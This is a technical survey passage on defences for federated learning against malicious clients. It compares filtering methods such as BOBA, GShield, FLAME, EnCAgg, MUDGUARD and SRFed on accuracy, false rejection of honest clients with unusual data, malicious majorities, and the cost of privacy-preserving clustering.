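BOBA, a two-stage method by Bao and He, keeps any update that could come from an honest client with some mix of classes, however unusual the mix.

In the first stage, the server estimates the $(c-1)$-dimensional space in which honest gradients should lie. It starts with gradients it computes from a few examples of each class. It then sets aside the $f$ client updates farthest from this space, where $f$ is the number of attackers the method is meant to tolerate, and refits the space to the remaining updates using a singular value decomposition. It repeats these two steps until the selection stops changing, which took three to five fits on average. Finally, it projects every update onto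 the space, which removes the part of each update that no mix of classes could produce.

The second stage works out which mix of classes would produce each projected update. The server's own class gradients mark the corners, so this requires solving a small set of linear equations. In the owl example, the space is the plane where the three coordinates sum to 1. The owl client's mix is 100% owls, which is unusual but possible, so the server keeps the update. An update of (−2, 2.5, 0.5) also lies in the plane, but it would require −200% cats, so the server rejects it.

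Because the estimates are imprecise, an honest client with no dogs in its data may get a slightly negative estimated share of dogs. Bao and He therefore accept shares down to −50%. This tolerance also lets attackers submit a wider range of updates. With ten classes, it makes the attack's part of their error bound six times as large as if the server accepted no negative shares.

The tests of BOBA used 15 malicious and 100 honest clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 54 malicious and 160 honest clients on AG-News, a set of news articles. For each dataset, the table gives the largest loss of recall in any class when there is no attack, in percentage points, followed by accuracy under the worst of three untargeted attacks, in percent.

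| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 20.1 / 89.2 | 9.4 / 54.8 | 5.3 / 77.0 |
| Multi-Krum on pairs | 5.2 / 88.8 | 4.2 / 24.3 | 3.5 / 9.3 |
| Geometric median | 6.1 / 78.0 | 4.1 / 42.0 | 0.5 / 76.2 |
| BOBA | 4.5 / 90.5 | 2.6 / 68.2 | 0.4 / 87.9 |

BOBA is best on both measures for all three datasets. The table also confirms that bucketing has a drawback, since pairing made Multi-Krum much fairer to individual classes but reduced its worst accuracy on AG-News from 77.0% to 9.3%.

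The server needs labelled examples of every class, 20 per class for the images and 30 for the news articles. This is far too little data to replace the clients, since a model trained on it alone reached only 23.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the server must know in advance which classes exist, and it may have no examples of a rare class. The experiments also used one gradient per round, which suits the mixture formula, and did not test backdoors or flipped labels.

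BOBA protects clients with unusual mixes of classes, but its guarantee doesn't cover the owl client either. The guarantee roughly requires every class to have more honest holders than the number of attackers the server tolerates, and only one client holds owls. With one tolerated attacker, the first stage sets aside one update, which could be the owl client's because of noise. The other nine updates differ only in their shares of cats and dogs, so the refitted space would take its second direction from noise and lose the owl direction.

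Li, Chen and colleagues also use a clean dataset with equal numbers of each class, but they test models instead of comparing updates. The server measures the global model's accuracy on each class and gives weak classes a high weight. It then tests each client's model in the same way, adds up the model's weighted accuracies and averages only the models with the highest totals. This could favour the owl client, since accuracy on owls gets a high weight when the global model recognises them poorly. The server would still need clean pictures of owls to measure this accuracy.

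### Learning a profile of honest behaviour

*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) compares clients with a profile from earlier rounds. The method assumes that no client attacks during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server computes cosine similarities between last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two groups with k-means and keeps the larger, denser group. It averages the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarities over the rounds. After that, it accepts a client with similarity $x$ only if $|x-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold.

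The tests had 50 clients, half of whom took part in each round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. With every defence, malicious clients began relabelling one class as another only after the safe rounds. The table gives the recall for the relabelled class, in percent, when 25% of clients were malicious.

| Dataset | FLAME, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 5 safe rounds | FLAME, 15 safe rounds | GShield, 15 safe rounds |
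|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0 | 92.3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| EMNIST digits | 87.3 | 97.9 | 86.7 | 88.4 |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 0.2 | 76.8 | 1.8 | 62.3 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 54.9 | 83.7 | 58.1 | 91.2 |

GShield outperforms its rivals in every comparison, and by a wide margin on the two network traffic datasets. Its lead on images nearly disappears with 15 safe rounds, which is odd because more time observing honest clients should help it. The paper's text mistakenly attributes gains of about 43 to 65 percentage points to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but the table shows them for CIC-Darknet2020. The text also reports a 412% improvement on Fashion-MNIST, which is impossible because every rival already has a recall of at least 80%.

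The method doesn't need clean data, but it does need rounds without attackers, and a server can't confirm that a round has none. A more basic problem is that the server rejects the smaller group even in those rounds, when everyone is assumed to be honest. Sameera K. M. and colleagues describe the rejected clients as outliers and low-quality contributors. The owl client would be one of them, so the profile of honest behaviour would exclude it, and the server would probably reject it in later rounds too. The paper tested only one level of skew and doesn't report how many honest clients GShield rejected. A fixed profile may also become outdated, since honest updates tend to become less similar as the model converges.

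### Keeping several groups

A server can also allow for more than one honest group. DeepSight accepts any cluster in which fewer than a third of the clients look suspicious. According to Bao and He, Ghosh and colleagues divide clients into groups with similar data and train a separate model for each group. In the owl example, the owl client would get a model that recognises owls, but it would be trained only on that client's data, which defeats the purpose of federated learning.

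Each group also needs its own honest majority. Suppose 80 of 100 clients are honest, with eight for each of ten classes. The 20 malicious clients are a small minority overall, but they can outnumber the honest clients in two groups at once. Merging groups restores the honest majority, but it also puts honest clients who look different back in the same group, which was the original problem.

### How often do filters reject honest clients with rare data?

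Few papers measure how false rejections change with the skew in clients' data. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) does so for a filter that doesn't use clustering. The server measures how much each update changes accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and rejects clients that do far worse than the round's median. It also rejects clients whose updates are too long or point too far from the coordinate-wise median. Shrestha and Joshi trained on MNIST with 50 clients and repeated each test five times. Ten of the clients were malicious and shifted every label by one digit.

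| | Dirichlet 0.5, no attack | Dirichlet 0.5, attack | Dirichlet 0.1, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updates rejected | 10.1% | 9.7% | 23.1% |
| Malicious updates rejected | – | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy with the filter | 98.5% | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy with trust weights only | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy with plain averaging | 98.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |

When the data became more skewed, the filter's false rejections more than doubled, and it also missed more attackers. Each round had ten clients, two of them malicious on average, so slightly more than half of the rejected updates at the higher skew were honest. The weighted version rejects no updates, even malicious ones, but gives less weight to clients with low trust scores. Against this attack, it was as accurate as the filter at the lower skew and about one point more accurate at the higher skew.

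The filter's direction test would reject the owl client. The test requires an update to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the coordinate-wise median, which is (0.8, 0.2, 0) in the example. The owl client's update is at right angles to this median, so its similarity is 0. The dog clients would pass with 0.47.

It is unclear whether clients like this one account for the 23.1% false positive rate. Shrestha and Joshi acknowledge that their rates don't show which honest clients the server rejected, or whether it rejected those with the most skewed data most often. With 40 honest clients, the same rate could mean that every client loses nearly one update in four, or that about nine clients lose all of theirs. The model still learns from every client in the first case, but not in the second. The false positive rates that Dao and colleagues measured on FEMNIST are averages of the same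 kind.

Two other recent papers mention the problem but don't measure it. *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of federated clinical diagnosis, warns that robust rules may discard real information about minority classes under severe skew, but it included no attackers and so couldn't compare that loss with the protection the rules provide. Even with plain averaging, F1 scores at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 varied by up to ±0.159 across repeated runs with identical settings, which would make a moderate loss hard to detect. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey from October, still lists distinguishing malicious updates from legitimate minority behaviour as future work.

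Besides losing its influence on the model, a rejected client can suffer damage to its reputation, exclusion from later tasks and missed payments. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists these harms and argues that developers should weigh them against the harm an undetected attacker could do. The balance depends on the application. A hospital that is the only one treating a rare disease may have joined because the shared model is poor at recognising it. A filter that rejected the hospital's updates every round would keep the model from improving on that disease.

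## What if malicious clients form the largest group?

A filter that keeps the largest group of similar updates works only if that group is honest. It fails when malicious clients make up more than half of the clients in a round. It can also fail when they are a minority of all clients, either because a round happens to include too many of them or because the honest clients form several smaller groups.

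### Why half is the limit

Suppose 50 of 100 clients send updates near a vector $a$ and the other 50 send updates near $b$. The honest clients could be either group, and the server would receive the same 100 vectors. A rule that uses only these vectors must therefore return the same answer $z$ in both cases. By the triangle inequality,

$$\max\big(\lVert z-a \rVert,\ \lVert z-b \rVert\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a-b \rVert$$

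so in one of the two cases the answer is wrong by at least half the distance between the groups, and the attackers can choose that distance. The server needs information from outside the round to break the tie, such as clean data or a few clients it already trusts.

A defense can also use an assumption about how attackers behave to decide which group is malicious. The PCA filter RFLBAT relies on attackers resembling one another more than honest clients do, so it would fail if the honest clients were the more similar group.

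FLAME's original tests, on images, word prediction and IoT traffic, included cases where 25% to 60% of clients were malicious. Below 50%, the filter admitted only honest clients and the backdoor success rate was 0%. (But in a separate filter test on CIFAR-10, about one in seven admitted clients was malicious.) Above 50%, most of the clients the filter admitted were malicious, and the defence failed. On images, the filter still rejected some malicious clients because the clients' data differed and the poisoned models were not all alike.

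When exactly half the clients were malicious, the filter admitted every model, as its size rule implies. With 100 clients, FLAME requires a group of at least 51. If the honest and malicious clients form two compact groups of 50, neither is large enough, and the first group that qualifies contains all 100 clients. The reported TNR is 100%, which seems to follow the usual definition, the share of honest clients that the filter admits. FLAME's own formula would give 50%, because half of the admitted clients were malicious.

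It is unclear how often attackers control half of a real federation. *FedGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence for that case, cites a 2019 source for the claim that over 90% of registered accounts on certain mobile operating systems may be compromised. Registered accounts are not training clients, but an attacker who can easily create accounts may be able to add clients just as easily.

### How a minority can win a round

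Servers often train with a random sample of clients. If a share $e$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws $n$ clients, the probability that at least half of them are malicious is

$$\sum_{k \ge n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

If 30% of clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, the probability that at least half of those drawn are malicious is 15%. FLAME would need a group of at least six to accept, but such a round has at most five honest clients, so any group it accepts includes an attacker. If the server draws 100 clients instead, the probability that at least half are malicious falls to about one in 45,000.

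| Malicious share of all clients | 10 drawn | 20 drawn | 100 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.3% | practically 0 |
| 30% | 15.0% | 4.8% | 0.002% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 24.5% | 2.7% |

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an analysis of client sampling, points out that malicious clients can control the result of any round that has more of them than the aggregation rule tolerates. Its guarantee therefore requires that no such round occur during training. If 30% of clients are malicious and ten are drawn per round, a run of 100 rounds would have about 15 in which honest clients lack a majority, and the chance of having no such rounds is about one in 12 million. Drawing 100 clients per round raises that chance to 99.8%.

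One bad round doesn't necessarily ruin the model. In Tolpegin and colleagues' label-flipping tests, the global model recovered after the attack stopped. But a filter that works in 85% of rounds protects the model much less than its results with a fixed malicious share suggest.

FLAME varied the number of clients in each round between 60 and 90, but this test could not produce this failure. Only 25 of the 100 clients in the population were malicious, so even if all 25 had landed in a round of 60, they would have made up only 42% of it.

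Honest clients can also lose to a minority when their data differ. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious and send similar updates, while the 70 honest clients form seven groups of ten, each with a different kind of data. The malicious group is now three times as large as any honest one. With $g$ honest groups of equal size, attackers form the largest group whenever their share exceeds

$$\frac{1}{g+1}$$

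This is 12.5% for seven groups and 9.1% for ten. The outcome depends on how the filter chooses:

| Rule | Clients accepted | Malicious share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | All 100 | 30% |
| Largest group | 30 malicious | 100% |
| More than half, malicious group far from the rest | 60 honest | 0% |
| More than half, malicious group close to some honest groups | 30 malicious, 30 honest | 50% |
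| More than half, with a strict distance limit | None | – |

A largest-group rule, such as FreqFed's, gives the attackers complete control. FLAME's rule merges groups until one has at least 51 clients. If the malicious group is far from the honest groups, six honest groups merge first, and the server loses only ten honest clients. If the malicious group is close to three of the honest groups, those four may merge first, which raises the malicious share from 30% to 50%. A strict distance limit, like the one in Fedward, prevents such merges but may leave the server with no group to accept.

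Small samples make this worse. If the server drew ten clients from this population, an average round would have three malicious clients and one from each honest group, so the attackers would form the largest group.

### Breaking the tie with clean data

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a server facing a malicious majority needs some clean data. Their paper, a later version of Zhao and Wan's *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, analyses a method that uses clean data only in the few directions with suspiciously high variance. If the attacker controls randomly chosen clients, the error of the estimated gradient is at most a constant times

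$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the honest share, $N$ is the number of clean examples, $n_k$ is the number of examples per client, and $\sigma$ limits how much gradients vary between examples. Reducing the honest share from 80% to 20% only doubles this bound. Liu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

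The tests used 500 clients, 400 of them malicious, and 50 clean examples. For linear regression, the method did about as well as older methods that also use clean data when there were 20 parameters, and better when there were 50 or 100. It also generally did better on MNIST with a small neural network, but the theory doesn't cover that result because its bound requires the number of clients to grow with the number of parameters divided by the honest share, a ratio of about 127,000 for this network. The theory also requires more than 40 directions at an honest share of 20%, while the regression tests used five. It also assumes that the clients' data and the clean data come from the same distribution, which rules out label skew.

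*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) takes a simpler approach and clusters clients by their models' loss on trusted, clean data. With up to 50% of clients malicious, this method was more accurate than the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks were added noise, flipped signs and poisoned data such as flipped labels, all of which tend to raise the loss. A backdoored model can have a normal loss on clean data, so the method would probably miss it.

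### EnCAgg starts from known honest clients

EnCAgg, the defence that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, relies on clients that the server already knows to be honest. There must be at least two, and they can make up at most half of all honest clients. Each round has six steps:

1. Project every client's gradient onto the round's first two principal components.
2. Measure the distances between all pairs of known honest clients in this projection, and use one of the shorter distances as the clustering radius. With four known clients there are six distances, and the default setting picks the second shortest.
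3. Run DBSCAN with this radius and keep the group that contains the two clients whose distance set it. If they are in no group and there are several to choose from, keep the one with the closest centre.
4. Remove any member of that group that is more than three radii from every known honest client. Keep the ungrouped clients as candidates.
5. Apply PCA again to the remaining gradients, and add artificial points near the edge of the honest group.
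6. Run DBSCAN again, discard the artificial points and average the full gradients of the clients in the honest group.

EnCAgg can work with a malicious majority because it chooses a group by its members instead of its size. The distance limit in step 4 is meant to stop a chain of close updates from pulling distant attackers into the group, which can happen with FLAME's filter.

The artificial points are meant to connect scattered honest clients to the honest group. Suppose DBSCAN's radius is 1, the honest group ends at 0 on a line, and an isolated honest client lies at 1.8. The gap is larger than the radius, but several artificial points around 0.9 would be close enough to both to connect them. A small neural network generates these points and learns from each round which of them joined the honest group. It can't distinguish honest clients from malicious ones, so the points could also connect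 a malicious client at 1.8.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two attacks that keep malicious updates close to honest ones. Plain averaging reached 82.0% without an attack, and EnCAgg reached 81.6%. DPFLA uses k-means and keeps the larger of two groups. FLTrust trains on a small clean dataset and compares the direction of each client's update with that of the resulting update.

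| Defence | LIE, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% malicious | LIE, 60% malicious | Min-Max, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| DPFLA | 39.5 | 41.4 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| FLGuardian | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| FLTrust | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| EnCAgg | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

EnCAgg barely loses accuracy when the share of malicious clients rises from 10% to 60%, while every other defence in the table collapses. FLTrust fails even though it, like EnCAgg, has outside information. Clean data can show which direction is right, but updates that stay close to honest ones can still pass a direction check. FLTrust did much better against a third attack, with 79.4% accuracy when 60% of clients were malicious.

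On a news recommendation task, EnCAgg's AUC fell only from 65.3 with 5% of clients malicious to 62.3 with 80%. AUC measures ranking quality, and random guessing scores 50. Against an attack designed for EnCAgg, with 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the next best defence.

These malicious shares are upper limits, however, because each malicious client decides independently in every round whether to attack or send an honest gradient. Zhang and colleagues don't give the probability of an attack. If 12 malicious clients out of 20 each attacked half the time, malicious updates would outnumber honest ones in only 0.3% of rounds. The collapse of the other defences suggests that malicious clients attacked more than half the time, but the tests don't show how often EnCAgg faced a malicious majority.

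Zhang and colleagues write that EnCAgg needs no access to trusted data. This is true only in the sense that the server holds no clean examples, because the known honest clients serve the same purpose. Relying on them also assumes a lot of trust. If eight of 20 clients are honest, the requirement that at least two and at most half of the honest clients be known means the server can already identify two to four of them. It could simply average their updates and ignore everyone else's. EnCAgg should have to beat that baseline, but the comparison doesn't include it.

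The parts of EnCAgg that this baseline lacks have weak support. On the news task with 10% of clients malicious, removing the artificial points lowered performance by about 0.1 points, and removing PCA lowered it by about 0.7. There is no such test with a malicious majority. Having known honest clients also doesn't solve the problem of honest clients forming separate groups. In the example with seven honest groups, EnCAgg might avoid the 30 attackers but keep only the group of ten that contains its reference clients.

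### MUDGUARD gives each group its own model

In *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the server clusters the updates, averages each group separately and sends each average only to that group's members, so it never has to decide which group is honest. If the clustering is right, attackers poison only their own model, even if they make up 90% of the clients.

The server first compares each pair of updates using an "adjusted" cosine similarity, which subtracts each update's mean from its values. It then represents each client by a row of its similarities to all clients, including itself, and runs DBSCAN with a radius of 1 on the Euclidean distances between these rows. The adjusted similarity ignores an update's length, although Wang and colleagues write that it captures both direction and length. Multiplying an update by ten also multiplies its mean by ten, so the similarity doesn't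 change. The version of MUDGUARD that works on encrypted data also discards length, because it uses only the signs of the values.

Wang and colleagues present a theorem that any radius below $\sqrt{2}$ keeps poisoned updates out of the honest group. The proof assumes each sign in a malicious update is an independent coin flip, so it covers random noise but not label flipping or backdoor attacks, where the signs depend on training.

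The same geometry also limits how different honest clients can be. If every pair of honest clients has similarity $\rho$, and they are equally similar to everyone else, the distance between their rows is

$$\sqrt{2}\,(1-\rho)$$

With a radius of 1, honest clients are close enough to be grouped only if $\rho$ is at least 0.29, and label skew or noise near convergence can easily push it below that. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) give an example with six honest clients and four that plant a backdoor. The malicious rows are almost identical, while the honest ones are mostly 1.1 to 1.5 apart. At the default radius of 1, the attackers would therefore form a group, but most of the honest clients would be too far apart to form one.

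The reported results are nevertheless good. The tests had 100 clients with moderately skewed data, and all of them took part in every round. The table gives, in percent, the accuracy for honest clients under two untargeted attacks and the success rates of two backdoors. The "no attack" column is for plain averaging over the honest clients alone.

| Data and malicious share | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, label flipping | Accuracy, attack tuned against Krum | Backdoor success, fixed trigger | Backdoor success, unusual images |
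|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 97.7 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, 90% | 96.9 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 56.2 | 55.9 | 54.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 48.9 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Honest clients lose little accuracy compared with training on their own, even when 90% of clients are malicious. The abstract gives a backdoor success rate of 0% to 5%, but with 90% malicious clients, the rate for unusual images was higher than that on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 models are also weak, reaching at most 56.2% accuracy in the table, so these results may not carry over to a well-trained network.

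Wang and colleagues assume that all malicious clients use the same kind of attack, and leave mixed attacks within a round as an open problem. In the 2022 version, they also argue that MUDGUARD suits servers that sample few clients, because 40 attackers among 100 clients would probably outnumber the honest ones in a round of ten. The probability of that is about 15%. They write that experiments confirm MUDGUARD's robustness to low sampling rates, but every client takes part in the listed settings. It is also unclear which group's model a client should receive after a round in which it was not sampled.

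In the fragmentation example, training a separate model for each group would keep the attackers' updates out of the honest groups' models. But each of the seven honest groups would have a model trained by only ten clients, with nothing learned from the other 60 honest clients. That may be acceptable if each client wants a model for its own use. A company that wants to release one model to everyone would still need clean data or trusted clients to choose among eight candidates, including the attackers' model.

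## Can updates be clustered without the server reading them, and at what cost?

The filters described so far need each client's update, or at least measurements taken from it. Updates can reveal the private data that federated learning is meant to protect, so many systems hide them from the server. The server can still cluster hidden updates using cryptography, but this takes far more computation and usually still reveals something about the clients.

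### What an update gives away

After one step of training from an untrained model, the server can use the formula for output-layer biases to work out a client's mix of labels from the changes in its biases. Wang and colleagues' MUDGUARD paper describes an attack that can recover training images almost pixel by pixel, by searching for artificial examples that would produce the same gradient.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the server is in a stronger position than an outsider who sees only the global model, because it can link what it learns to a particular client. Filtering is hard to reconcile with privacy, since DeepSight and similar filters deliberately measure how varied a client's labels are.

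### What secure aggregation leaves for a filter

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the toy round, the first and fifth clients might agree on 40. If we ignore the numbers they share with other clients, the first sends 41.0 instead of 1.0, and the fifth sends −49.0 instead of −9.0. The random numbers cancel, so the server still gets the correct total of −5.0, but it can't identify which client caused the damage.

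*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that secure aggregation was designed for sums, while many robust rules need other operations. Some rules can still work with sums, such as the geometric median, which a server can approximate with a few secure sums, although this doesn't identify any malicious clients.

*FedGT* (2023) tests the summed updates of subgroups to find malicious clients. Suppose nine clients form a three-by-three grid and the server sees the sum for each row and column. If one row and one column look wrong, the client where they cross is the suspect. But two malicious clients in different rows and columns produce four suspects, two of them honest. Each sum also contains the noise of three clients, which makes a small shift harder to detect.

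Clients can instead add random noise to their updates before sending them. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) warns that this changes the statistics that robust rules rely on. In the toy model, noise three times as large as the natural spread $s$ multiplies every detection threshold by about 3.2.

### The cost when updates are readable

For $n$ clients and $p$ parameters, comparing every pair of updates takes about $n^2p/2$ multiplications. With 100 clients and 20 million parameters, the updates fill 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the 4,950 pairs need 99 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. Clustering the resulting 100 by 100 table takes almost no time.

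A truncated singular value decomposition, which finds only the leading components, repeatedly multiplies the table of updates by a vector, then multiplies the table's transpose by the result. Each repetition takes $2np$ multiplications, or 4 billion here. Ten repetitions would take 40 billion per component, so PCA and pairwise clustering take about the same amount of computation at this scale. With 10,000 clients, the pairwise comparisons would take about 10,000 times as much computation, while each component would take only 100 times as much.

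### Private FLAME splits each update in two

In the private version of FLAME, each client splits every number it sends into two random-looking shares that add up to the original, such as 7.1 and −6.8 for 0.3. One share goes to the main server and the other to an external server. Neither server can learn anything from its share alone, but if the servers collude, they can add the shares and read every update.

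To add two hidden numbers, each server just adds its own shares. Multiplying hidden numbers $x$ and $y$ is harder. The usual method uses random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c = ab$, which the servers also hold only as shares. They reveal $x-a$ and $y-b$ to each other and then use

$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

to compute shares of the product. Every multiplication therefore needs fresh random numbers and communication between the servers.

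Clustering also involves decisions that depend on hidden values. HDBSCAN builds a minimum spanning tree, so the servers would have to find the next shortest link without seeing any distances. Nguyen and colleagues use DBSCAN instead, which mainly compares each distance with a radius. The servers find a suitable radius by binary search.

For the Reddit word predictor, with 100 clients and about 20 million parameters, one round took 22,082 seconds, or about six hours. The two servers had a fast local connection with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds. If the pairwise products took most of the time, the servers computed about 4.5 million of them per second.

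Nguyen and colleagues consider this acceptable because phones are often offline, so rounds involve waiting anyway. It may be acceptable for a model that needs few rounds, but 100 rounds would take almost 26 days.

### The KIT implementation protects against cheating servers

Private FLAME protects updates from servers that follow the protocol but try to read them. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a protocol that also protects against servers that cheat, as long as at least one is honest. Each hidden number $x$ comes with a hidden check value $\alpha x$, where no server knows $\alpha$. A server that alters its share of $x$ would have to guess $\alpha$ to make the check value match, with about a $2^{-64}$ chance of success.

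The table shows the results for models with 100,000 parameters. Comparing the clients by cosine similarity dominates both time and data traffic.

| Clients | Total time | Time for cosine similarities | Total data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 s | 1.5 s | 385 MB |
| 20 | 13.9 s | 6.7 s | 1,401 MB |
| 30 | 24.3 s | 14.8 s | 3,054 MB |
| 40 | 38.7 s | 27.0 s | 5,355 MB |
| 50 | 55.0 s | 41.1 s | 8,289 MB |

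Comparing five times as many clients took 28 times as long, close to the 25 times expected from $n^2$ scaling. At the same rate, the comparisons for 100 clients and 20 million parameters would require about nine hours and 6.4 terabytes of traffic.

Real use would take more resources than the benchmarks show, because they leave out preprocessing, the most demanding part of this protocol, which includes producing the random numbers for multiplication. Yordanov also ran everything on one computer with a simulated network delay of one millisecond. With 300,000 parameters, only the test with ten clients finished. Yordanov did not test any attacks and relies on FLAME's original results for robustness.

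That reliance is questionable, because the clustering rule seems to have changed. Yordanov sets DBSCAN's minimum number of neighbours to $n/2 + 1$, so a group can form only if some client has a majority of the round's clients within its radius. FLAME also accepts a majority connected only through a chain of close neighbours. The new rule may be better at rejecting such chains, but it may also find no group when honest clients are scattered.

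Yordanov tried a faster "leaky" version that reveals the length of each update and the cosine similarity of each pair. With 50 clients, it saved only two of the 55 seconds, because the servers still had to compute the similarities. The lengths and similarities determine the updates' positions relative to one another, so a server could use them to draw a PCA plot and see which clients hold similar data. Yordanov concludes that the time saved doesn't justify revealing this information.

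Reducing the number of parameters would help much more. The servers could project the updates onto 10,000 random directions before comparing them. A projection needs only additions and multiplications by public numbers, so each server can project its own shares without communicating. Projecting would cut the number of secret multiplications by a factor of 2,000 for a model with 20 million parameters. But in the toy model, it would make the smallest shift that pairwise comparison can detect about 6.7 times larger.

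### SRFed compares each client only with the global model

Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, avoids both pairwise comparison and the need for a second server. SRFed uses functional encryption, in which a key unlocks the result of one chosen calculation without unlocking the data themselves. Each client encrypts its local model and gives the server a key for one number per layer, the layer's projection onto the same layer of the global model:

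$$V_{i,l} = \frac{w_{i,l} \cdot w_l}{\lVert w_l \rVert} = \lVert w_l \rVert + \frac{\Delta_{i,l} \cdot w_l}{\lVert w_l \rVert}$$

Here $w_{i,l}$ is layer $l$ of client $i$'s model, $w_l$ is the same layer of the global model, and $\Delta_{i,l}$ is the client's update to it. The server uses k-means to group the clients by these projections. In every round, it rejects the group whose members are least similar to their centre and averages the rest.

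This takes about $np$ multiplications instead of $n^2p/2$, but it discards most of the update. If a layer of the global model is (3, 4), the updates (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) both give a projection of 5, the same as no update. The filter can't detect any change at right angles to the global layer, however large.

SRFed nevertheless did well in Lu's tests, which had 20 clients and skewed MNIST and CIFAR-10 data. When half the clients relabelled one digit as another on the more skewed MNIST data, the model still recognised 70% of the images of the relabelled digit. The share was almost 0% under the rival defences, although overall accuracy stayed above 80%. Protection weakened on the more skewed CIFAR-10 data as the number of malicious clients grew. Lu tested label flipping and random noise, but not backdoors with a trigger.

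Lu also compared the time for a full training run on MNIST with that of two other encrypted systems, ShieldFL and ESB-FL. ShieldFL uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. ESB-FL uses functional encryption but has no filter.

| Hours | SRFed | ShieldFL | ESB-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training and encryption | 19.51 | 14.23 | 5.16 |
| Filtering and averaging | 9.09 | 51.97 | 31.43 |
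| Communication | 0.09 | 1.51 | 0.09 |
| Total | 28.69 | 67.71 | 36.68 |

The totals seem to add up the training time of all 20 clients. SRFed takes 28.37 seconds to encrypt one model, or 15.8 hours for 20 clients over 100 rounds, which is most of the 19.51 hours in the table. If the clients worked in parallel, SRFed would need about 10 hours, ShieldFL 54 and ESB-FL 32, so SRFed's advantage would be larger than Lu reports.

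The server learns every client's projections and which clients it accepted. It also sees the global model, but until the last round every parameter has a small constant added to it. The constant hides little, because it must be tiny compared with the model and it cancels when the server subtracts one round's model from the next.

A more serious weakness is that the server tells the clients whose models to include when they create the key for the average. A dishonest server could name a single client and decrypt that client's model, unless the others noticed and refused. Lu's security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol.

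### MUDGUARD compares only signs

MUDGUARD uses at least three servers and tolerates cheating by fewer than half of them, even if those servers collude with malicious clients. To reduce the work of comparing updates, each client reduces its gradient to signs, one bit per parameter, and splits each bit into random shares for the servers.

If two clients' signs differ in $h$ of $p$ places, their cosine similarity is $1 - 2h/p$. For example, sign vectors that differ in two of eight places have a similarity of 0.5. Each server can find its share of the differences without contacting the others, but the servers must communicate to convert the bits to ordinary numbers before counting them. They then cluster the rows of the similarity table as before, but keep the distances hidden.

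For ResNet-18, an image network, the servers needed 24 seconds and 5,151 megabytes per round. Without the sign method and another shortcut, they needed 71 seconds and 15,573 megabytes. If all servers followed the protocol, they needed 1.3 seconds and 35 megabytes.

These costs look too low for the default setting of 100 clients. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so comparing every pair of clients would involve about 55 billion pairs of signs, and 5,151 megabytes is less than one bit per pair of signs. Perhaps the cost tests used fewer clients, or the reported traffic leaves out part of the conversion.

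Signs also make clustering less accurate. With 60% of clients flipping labels on MNIST, the true positive rate fell from 97.4% with full gradients and no privacy protection to 92.9% with the complete system. Part of that drop may come from the noise clients add for privacy.

They add this noise because grouping can place one honest client among attackers, who can then subtract their own updates from the group's total and recover the honest one. The servers also send all the clients a table of which clients are close to each other, so every participant can see who seems to hold similar data.

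### Should the list of rejected clients be secret?

Even if the updates stay hidden, the list of rejected clients can reveal private information. In the earlier example, anyone who saw the owl client rejected round after round could infer that its data were unusual. SRFed sends the list of accepted clients to every participant. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether the servers in private FLAME learn it.

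Hiding the list would add little computation. The servers could multiply each update by a secret 0 or 1 before adding the updates up. For 100 clients and 20 million parameters, this takes 2 billion secret multiplications, about 2% of the number needed for pairwise comparison. But if the filter rejected the same honest client every time, the operator could not see it and the client would have no way to object.
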